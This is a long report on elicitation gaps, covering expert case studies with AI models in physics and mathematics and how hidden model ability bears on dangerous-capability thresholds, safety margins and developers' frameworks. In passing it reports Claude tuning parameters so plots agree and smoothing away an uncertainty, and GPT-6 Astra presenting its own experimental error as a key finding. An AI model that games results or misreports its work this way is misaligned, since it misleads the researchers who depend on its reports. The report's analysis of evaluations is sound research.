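As a model improves, a person needs better judgement to raise its score. If a model is right 95% of the time and a novice 60%, the model is right in 93% of the cases where only one of them is. The novice will lower the score unless they choose the correct answer in more than 93% of those cases. A specialist who is right 90% of the time needs to choose correctly in only 68% of such cases, but even perfect judgement would add no more than 4.5 points, since the model is wrong only 5% of the time. Work without a fixed right answer, such as speeding up the script in METR's pilot, has no such ceiling, and a person who can see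 what the model's solution still lacks may be able to improve it much further.

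## Expert case reports and records of ordinary use

Anthropic's biologists had 16 hours with a model, but a specialist working on their own problem may spend weeks with one. Some specialists, mostly in physics and mathematics, have published accounts of such work. These accounts record details that trials usually leave out, such as which mistakes the model made and what the specialist wrote back.

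### A physics paper in two weeks

In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, gives an unusually full account of the last two weeks of December 2025, which he spent getting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a research paper. The paper had to correct a prediction about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles when an electron and a positron collide. The correction was needed at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem that would suit a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself.

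He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed badly. He then tried coaching Claude under strict rules. He could give it only text instructions and could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini.

The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude worked through them one at a time and saved a summary of each in a separate file, so it could look up earlier results. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft.

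The draft soon looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree. In one plot it had dropped a source of uncertainty as too large and smoothed the curve. The formula the rest of the paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this. He then told Claude which part was wrong and told it to derive that part from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations that used it.

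Not all of this help required a physicist. The last column of the table is an inference from Schwartz's account:

| Problem | What Schwartz did | Could software have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude lost track of a long project | Had it split the work into tasks and keep notes in files | Yes |
| It skipped half of the first stage | Pointed out the missing tasks | Yes, with a checklist |
| It stopped looking after finding one error | Asked it to check again until it found nothing new | Yes |
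| It made mistakes in calculations | Had GPT and Gemini check them | Partly, since all three models sometimes missed the same terms |
| It did not know how to test its results | Named the standard checks in the field | Perhaps, if a physicist had helped design the software |
| It used a formula from another system | Found the error and explained where it was | Doubtful, since Claude had not found it |

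The team score (T) was far above the single-prompt score (S), since the same model failed with a single prompt but, as part of a team, produced a paper that other physicists now use. A well-equipped agent might have closed part of that gap by itself, but Schwartz didn't test one, so the case doesn't show how far T exceeded the autonomous score (A).

Schwartz estimates that the project, which took two weeks with AI, would have taken him three to five months alone or one to two years with a student. By that estimate, he worked about 6.5 to 11 times as fast with AI as he would have alone. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had sped them up, so his estimate may also be wrong, but confusing two weeks with three months would be a much larger mistake than theirs.

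Anthropic (2026) contrasts this close supervision with a case in which the model needed less help. Physicists had worked out by hand formulas for how small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact. The formulas became unmanageably long as the number of gluons grew. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. GPT-5.2, running in a scaffold, then derived the same formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours.

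In this case, people supplied the problem and the first few examples, and the model supplied a step they had not found. A and T were probably close for that step. But the people who launched the 12-hour run had one advantage over someone starting fresh, because they already had reason to think a short formula existed.

### Proofs about fluids and prime numbers

The best-known cases come from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. The same question arises for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. A blow-up is easier to construct if an outside force may act on the fluid.

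Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on these equations with several AI models. In August 2026, after most of a year of slow progress, they proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) credits the underlying approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended it with significant AI input, then spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

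*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes how they went further in November. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved blow-up for the Euler equations without an outside force, and the two of them did the same for Navier–Stokes. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have versions in Lean. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts had thought might work. It builds an approximate solution numerically, then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

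Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, so mathematicians still had to work out its strategy after Alpöge released it.

In the fluid work, people chose the problems, knew which approaches were promising and made the arguments readable. Beyond that, it's hard to separate their contribution from the models'. Tao calls the use of AI heavy but doesn't say which steps came from people and which from the models. These results also don't show whether the specialists were necessary. Testing that would require giving the same models the same problems without specialists.

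### Results with little expert guidance

OpenAI came close to such a test in September 2026, with a different model and a much larger budget. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on September 1 and a week later announced a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth outside force allowed. About 10,000 agents took part. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, and that the same effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

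That is about 13 million tokens per agent, within the range the AI Security Institute uses for a single attempt at a cyber task. But the whole run used more than 3,000 times the 36 million tokens that Schwartz's project used. So the result is evidence of a very high A, though few users could afford to reproduce it.

People also influenced the run. Axios reports that OpenAI started it after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Such a rumour makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on an attempt, even though it contains no mathematics. Live Science also reports claims that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, which used a smooth outside force on the Euler equations, may have given OpenAI's models a head start. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the claims were true, the agents would have indirectly received some expert guidance.

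Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested models under more controlled conditions. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality much longer. Five agents tried each problem once, with no hints. They could write and run code, and they did the whole set once with web search and once without:

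| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search | Average cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

The last figure is what GLM 5.3 would have cost at standard rates. With one run per problem, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had used AI tools when they first solved their problems, so answers may have leaked.

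Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback over several turns would substantially improve even the weakest agents. They didn't test this, but an expert could clearly have caught some of the errors. For example, one problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

An expert could have added almost nothing to GPT-6 Astra's answers. The graders at first marked several correct answers wrong, until the contributors checked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. A specialist supervising the model might have sent those answers back for correction and made them worse.

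### Does the next model still need the expert?

Schwartz had to tell Claude Opus 4.5 that it had copied a formula from the wrong system. Ten months later, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra avoided a similar mistake on the problem with four dimensions without a hint. Perhaps a model's successor will do without help much of what the model can now do only with an expert's guidance.

These tasks differ too much to settle the question, though. Schwartz's project would have taken an expert months and ended in a paper, whereas the calculations in *TheoPhysEval* take about a day and end in a number. Experts had also done part of the work before the agents started. For example, one contributor asked how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. The organisers added a formula for how the material responds and values for the quantities involved, so that the answer would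 be a number they could check. An agent that solves such a problem does so without further guidance, but the prompt already contains a specialist's choices about what to calculate and under what assumptions.

A better test would give each new model the specialist's original prompt, with the same tools and computing budget, and have experts grade the results without knowing where they came from. It would also need to rerun the older model with a larger budget, since extra computation might explain some of the improvement that seems to come from the specialist's guidance. Specialists would have to work with the new model too, on both the old tasks and harder ones.

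Suppose, with invented figures, that the results out of 50 tasks were these:

| Model and tasks | Model alone | Expert with model | Gain from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, original tasks | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Newer model, original tasks | 35 | 42 | 7 |
| Newer model, harder tasks | 10 | 32 | 22 |

On the original tasks, the newer model alone performs as well as the expert did with the older one. On harder tasks, the expert still gains nearly as much as before, so a single-prompt test of the newer model would still underestimate what experts could do with it. A tester who looked only at the original tasks would wrongly conclude that guidance was becoming unimportant.

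Schwartz's paper is no longer suitable for this test because he published it in January 2026, and newer models may have been trained on it. Disconnecting the model from the internet wouldn't solve this. Most agents in *TheoPhysEval* did about as well without web search, even on problems that required formulas from published papers, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised much of the literature. Specialists would therefore have to keep their solutions unpublished until the next models came out.

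Physicists report that guidance still matters on less well-defined work. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the original proves too hard, and often propose problems about uninteresting details. Schwartz similarly thinks that models lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. These are impressions, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify theirs.

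The guidance does not always have to come from an expert. Chandra and colleagues note that some people who prompted agents to solve open problems in mathematics had no formal training in the subject. Even a novice can use a proof checker to find out whether a mathematical result is right.

### Missing failures and disputed credit

A Lean-checked proof is strong evidence that people can get such a result with a model's help, however many attempts it took. But a single success does not show how often other specialists would succeed.

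People rarely write up failed projects. Schwartz mentions that he now tries ambitious problems with AI and that most attempts fail, but he describes in detail only the one that worked. Suppose 200 specialists each try a hard problem with a model, and each has a 2% chance of success. About four will succeed and publish. A reader who sees four impressive papers can't tell whether they came from 200 attempts or from five.

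One published failure involves Claude Opus 4.5, the model Schwartz used. In early 2026, Epoch AI asked it to analyse some data and write an article about the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that, even after two rounds of staff comments, the article looked acceptable at first sight but had so many problems of style and accuracy that the reviewer would rather have started again. Two rounds is far less feedback than Schwartz gave over two weeks, so more might have rescued the article, but by then writing it by hand might have been quicker.

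The organisations that publish these successes often have an interest in them. Anthropic published Schwartz's account of using its model, and OpenAI announced the result of its own run. The results may still be correct, but a company is more likely to publicise its model's best work than its typical work.

Credit is hard to divide even when a specialist tries to be exact. Schwartz's paper credits Claude with all of the calculations, including that of the one-loop soft function. In his longer account, Claude kept making unjustified claims about that calculation until GPT solved the integral and Claude incorporated the answer. A reader who judged Claude's ability by the paper's acknowledgments would therefore overestimate it slightly, and would also miss how much depended on Schwartz's one correction to the central formula, which was quick to write but took hours of expert work to justify.

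### Records of ordinary use

If researchers analyse all the records of everyday use, they see failures as well as successes. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt from February 2026 to use such records instead of a trial. Amy Deng, a METR researcher, examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much it had raised their productivity.

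A transcript shows what the person asked for, what the agent did and how often the person had to step in. A study of transcripts doesn't require anyone to work without AI, so it avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial with developers. But a transcript cannot show how long the person would have taken without the agent, so someone has to estimate that.

Deng's title presents the result as an upper bound on productivity gains. Time savings estimated from transcripts can overstate those gains because people also give agents work they would otherwise have skipped, so nobody would have spent some of the hours counted as saved. METR's staff are also unusually experienced with AI agents, so their results might not apply to other people.

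Counting output is easier but can exaggerate the gain more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues in a METR note that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That lower limit is still a large gain, but it is far below eightfold.

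Usage records could also show whether experienced users succeed more often than new ones, which would help test the claim that skilled users bring out more of a model's ability. A simple comparison can mislead, because people who get poor results tend to stop using the product. Suppose 500 new users succeed in 40% of their conversations and another 500 succeed in 60%, for an average of 50%. If 400 of the first group and 100 of the second quit, the remaining users will average 56%, even though nobody has become better at using the model.

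Experienced users may also bring harder problems, which would hide any improvement in their skill. Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by following the same people over time and comparing their results on similar tasks. Even then, a user's results might improve because the company had released a better model during the study.

### High benchmark scores and unfinished work

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on *TheoPhysEval* might suggest that it could take over much of a researcher's job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested this on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the models' output by the criteria they would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

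GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

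Newer models did not change the overall result. The six models that fell short in Hong's November test included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

This result is partly built into the test, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped one basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a small but direct example of a model doing alone what once needed a person, and a test that keeps only unsolved tasks will not show it.

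Freelance work shows a similar gap between benchmark scores and finished products. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports results on real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compared each agent's work with a paid professional's and rated Claude Fable 5's at least as good on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The newer agents also had better scaffolds, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

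Both tests measure what a model produces by itself, but a user who can spot its mistakes could get better results from it. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who noticed the mistake could raise the token limit and rerun the experiment instead of publishing the finding.

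## What elicitation gaps mean for dangerous-capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around a model's weights. In the simplest scheme, testers score the model, add a safety margin for ability the test did not bring out, and clear the model if the total is below the threshold.

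Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 48. The developer then adds a margin for ability it thinks the test missed. A margin of 10 brings the total to 58, so the model stays below the threshold, but a margin of 15 brings it to 63, which is over. For the same test score, the decision depends only on the developer's estimate of what the test missed.

### How wide a margin needs to be

A margin equal to the average elicitation gap would be too small, because about half of all gaps are larger than that. Suppose, with invented figures, that retests of earlier models show gaps averaging 8 points and following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The model that scored 48 is really over the threshold if its gap exceeds 12 points, which has a 21% chance. The riskiest models are those that only just pass:

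| Margin | Highest score that passes | Chance that a model with this score is really over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | just under 52 | 50% |
| 10 | just under 50 | 34% |
| 15 | just under 45 | 8% |
| 20 | just under 40 | 1% |

Developers have too few retests to estimate such figures properly, and some gaps are very large. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one kind of cyber task rose from 5% to 71% with a better scaffold. Adding a 66-point margin to test scores would put every model over a threshold of 60%, even one that scored zero. When a scaffold makes that much difference, the developer has to build a good one before testing, because no workable margin can make up for a bad one.

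The margin also has to cover any growth in the gap before the next test. If the gap is 8 points at release and widens by 2 points a month as people build better tools, a developer needs a margin of at least 14 points if it retests every three months, or at least 20 if it retests every six.

Adding points also requires a numerical score, which many tests don't produce. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Expert red teaming mostly yields opinions, and it isn't clear how a 10-point adjustment would apply to them.

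### Whose misuse the threshold describes

Most benchmarks test the model by itself, while a threshold for misuse concerns people who have the model. The table shows an invented case for the model that scored 48:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the model (H) | 10 | 58 |
| Score with the model (T) | 40 | 64 |
| Uplift (T − H) | 30 | 6 |
| Margin that would turn 48 into T | −8 | 16 |

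These novices do worse with the model than it does alone, as happened in several of the trials, so the right margin for them is negative. For the experts, even a margin of 15 points is slightly too small. A developer that applied a margin of 10 points to everyone would overestimate the novices' performance by 18 points and underestimate the experts' by 6.

It also matters whether the threshold concerns what people can achieve or how much the model helps them. The experts gain only 6 points but cross the threshold of 60, while the novices gain five times as much and stay well below it.

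Some thresholds involve no user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, which a model meets if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The relevant score is the autonomous score (A), and users' mistakes don't reduce the risk. The margin has to allow for better scaffolds and larger token budgets, both of which have raised cybersecurity scores a great deal.

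Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

- CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of a known kind and use them with potentially catastrophic results.
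- CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

CB-1 is a threshold for uplift among people with some training. CB-2 depends on whether the model could replace a specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic has in mind a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. A tester would ideally compare one such team with the model to another with the specialist instead. Anthropic's crop-disease exercises did not do this, because the specialists had the model too.

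Such a team would also have far more time than any test allows. Five researchers working for a year put in about 10,000 hours, more than 600 times as long as a participant in one of Anthropic's 16-hour trials.

### What developers and the European Union require

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required the company to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its current models and a threshold. (Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.) In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with more general requirements to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would raise a model's performance on the same tasks. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough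 for it to set the size of the buffer precisely.

The sixfold buffer may have been too small anyway. The AI Security Institute estimates that elicitation techniques are equivalent to five to twenty times more training computation, which suggests that the buffer would have covered only the low end of the range.

The version in force since July 8, 2026 is even less specific. It sets no margin, and in its main text Anthropic no longer asks testers to match adversaries' effort. Anthropic commits to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, and says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets Anthropic adopt better tests as they appear, but outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether the testers tried hard enough.

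OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* handle the problem differently. The table compares their 2025 versions with Anthropic's current policy.

| Rules | Must testers match realistic attackers? | Margin | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in the main text, though Anthropic adopted this aim in 2024 | None | A risk report every three to six months, covering all public models |
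| OpenAI | Yes, tests should approximate what the attackers in question could get from the model | No set margin | For new models and significant updates |
| Google DeepMind | Partly, since testers should give the model suitable scaffolds and tools | An alert level below the threshold | At regular intervals |
| European Union | Yes | Required, but without a number | Updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |

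The European code is the most explicit about margins. Signatories must allow for the limits of their own assessments, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability. Google DeepMind's alert level has a similar effect. It identifies models that may still be below the threshold but could cross it before the next round of tests.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra neared the critical cybersecurity threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI can test the model again at each review.

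OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. Its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same test result could have different consequences under each.

Matching attackers and keeping a margin are partly substitutes. If the red team is as capable as the likely attackers, the margin has to cover only later improvements. But how strict a requirement to match attackers is depends on who the developer expects them to be. A company that expects lone novices could meet it with much less work than one that expects a funded team of biologists.

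### Mythos 5 and the threshold for new weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Generalists using the model were competitive with specialists in the crop exercise, but the model's performance depended on the user's expertise. A model that still needs expert steering has not fully replaced the expert. This offers only limited reassurance for CB-2, because the team Anthropic imagines includes people with PhDs who might steer the model well enough.

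Anthropic also revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold on May 26, shortly before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier test was whether a model could "significantly help", and the new one is whether it could "functionally substitute" for experts. A model can now give significant uplift and still fall short of CB-2.

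Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, since almost any good research tool helps a weapons programme to some degree. But raising a threshold has the same effect as cutting the margin. In the invented example, a model that scores 48 fails with a threshold of 60 and a margin of 15. It passes if the developer raises the threshold to 65 or cuts the margin to 10. Outsiders can check such a decision more easily if the developer also reports how the model would have fared under the old definition.

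Crossing CB-2 would also have changed less at Anthropic than one might expect from such a serious threshold. Under its own plan, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and would tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. The stricter measures, which include security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

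The same question arose in September with the model's successor, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2 but warned that this level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since late May. They also noted that Anthropic already treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give the kind of help that CB-1 describes. The lower threshold is therefore no longer in dispute for those models, and the risk they pose depends on their safeguards.

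### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now the company assesses this only in AI research itself. It would consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
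- AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

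The first case concerns the autonomous score (A). The second depends on what a whole company achieves with its models, which is a team score (T) on a very large scale. Skilled users produced that result, so nobody has to guess how much more they could get from the model than the testers did. The difficulties are measuring the rate of progress and working out what caused it.

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on this threshold before. In its November *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The models scored too high on the automated tests for those tests to show they were below the threshold, whatever the margin, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

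METR had much better access to private information when it reviewed Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but calls it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

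The disagreement was over a difference too small for any available method to measure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn the ninefold yearly gain into a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2.

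With a margin of even 0.03, the indicator would have reached the threshold. Anthropic had a reason not to add one, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

By October the evidence was stronger but still imprecise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how quickly Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks. As Brinsa summarises it, most of the team thought the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the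 increase at that point.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but even if they are accurate, a 12-fold gain in personal speed could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computation for training. If algorithms have to account for the whole increase in the pace of progress, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the output requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Because the easiest discoveries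 come first, sustaining the faster pace takes even more, perhaps a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, which is a firmer position than METR's view of the July models. Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

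The public can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The review also came out 16 weeks after the date it covers. If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, a regulator relying on published reviews would not have learned that this was plausible until November, when Anthropic already had newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

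### Longer tests and regular trials

Wider margins are the easiest way to allow for hidden ability, but a developer can't learn from them how much there is. Longer tests with experts could help measure it. Testers would not have to run every test for a year, because they could record scores along the way and see whether people are still improving.

Suppose a team's score rises by 4 points each time its working time doubles, up to 16 hours. If that trend continued, six more doublings, to about 1,000 hours, would add 24 points. If the score had instead stopped rising after eight hours, the 16-hour test would probably be long enough. This kind of projection is rough, because people may get stuck later or find a better approach, but it gives a reason to choose one margin over another. AISI already publishes curves of this kind for models' token budgets.

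Expert trials are hard to arrange, and nobody has yet settled how to score research that has no known answer. Luca Righetti argues in a post for METR that evaluators should start testing designs now, before they need the results.

Righetti also proposes a series of randomised trials outside the release schedule, perhaps two a year at first. A developer would still run benchmarks on every new model, and each trial would show how well those benchmark scores predict what people can do. In the invented example, novices in a trial score 40 with a model that scores 48 alone, so testers could subtract 8 points from new models' scores until the next trial.

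The correction could soon be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle badly written prompts much better, so novices might get closer to the model's own score, or exceed it, within a single six-month interval. A developer would be safer treating the −8 correction as specific to one generation of models than as permanent.

The proposal works only if a release can be at least partly reversed. A company that keeps a model's weights private can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. A company can't recall weights it has published, so the trial would have to come before release, or the margin would have to cover everything users might later learn to do with the model.

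The trials would also need to be larger than Active Site's. One with about 700 people, enough to reliably detect a doubling of novices' success rate, would cost $8.4 million at Active Site's cost per person. The real figure should be lower because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed and companies could share them. Adding another model to a trial is straightforward, though each model needs enough participants of its own.

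Retesting the model itself is quicker. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the critical cybersecurity threshold. It strengthened its safeguards, ran more evaluations, and concluded two weeks later that the model did meet the threshold. A company that had treated the first result as final might have released the model under weaker rules.

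Frequent retesting can also make each test worse. Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them. Developers could run simple automated tests often and do a deeper assessment when a score changes sharply.

### Safeguards before proof

A developer can also add safeguards before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, calling the stronger protections precautionary. OpenAI was likewise planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). This reduces the harm from an elicitation gap because the developer doesn't need an exact score to justify protection.

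Better elicitation helps only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its biological weapons filters in the eleven months after it first deployed them in May 2025. Better elicitation would not have fixed this, because Anthropic had already decided the models needed the filters.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Filters also block some legitimate scientific questions, which is a greater loss as models become more useful to scientists.

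The evidence on novices gives some reason to think developers could allow too much for abilities that their tests miss. Models helped novices in Active Site's laboratory trial less than forecasters had expected, and Righetti reports that several people lowered their risk estimates as a result. A developer that assumes a model has large hidden abilities whenever a test looks incomplete will sometimes restrict a model that helps attackers very little.

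In the bell-curve example, about 21 of every 100 models that score 48 are really over the threshold of 60. A margin of 10 would clear all 100, including those 21, while a margin of 15 would restrict all 100, including the 79 that are under the threshold. The wider margin is better if missing a dangerous model does more than about four times as much harm as restricting a harmless one.

For weapons that could kill millions, that condition is easy to meet. But if the threshold concerns novices and their average gap is −8 points instead of 8, almost none of the 100 models exceeds it, and the wider margin has drawbacks and hardly any benefit. The laboratory result is therefore a good argument against a large margin for novices who used mid-2025 models, but a much weaker one when applied to newer models or to CB-2, which concerns funded teams with PhDs.

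Developers can use different margins for different purposes. Righetti separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Filters can take months to develop, and early use shows where they block too much. In the first example, a developer could start work on safeguards when the score plus 15 reaches 60, and require them to be fully in place when the score plus 10 reaches 60. A score of 48 would then trigger the work but not yet delay a release.
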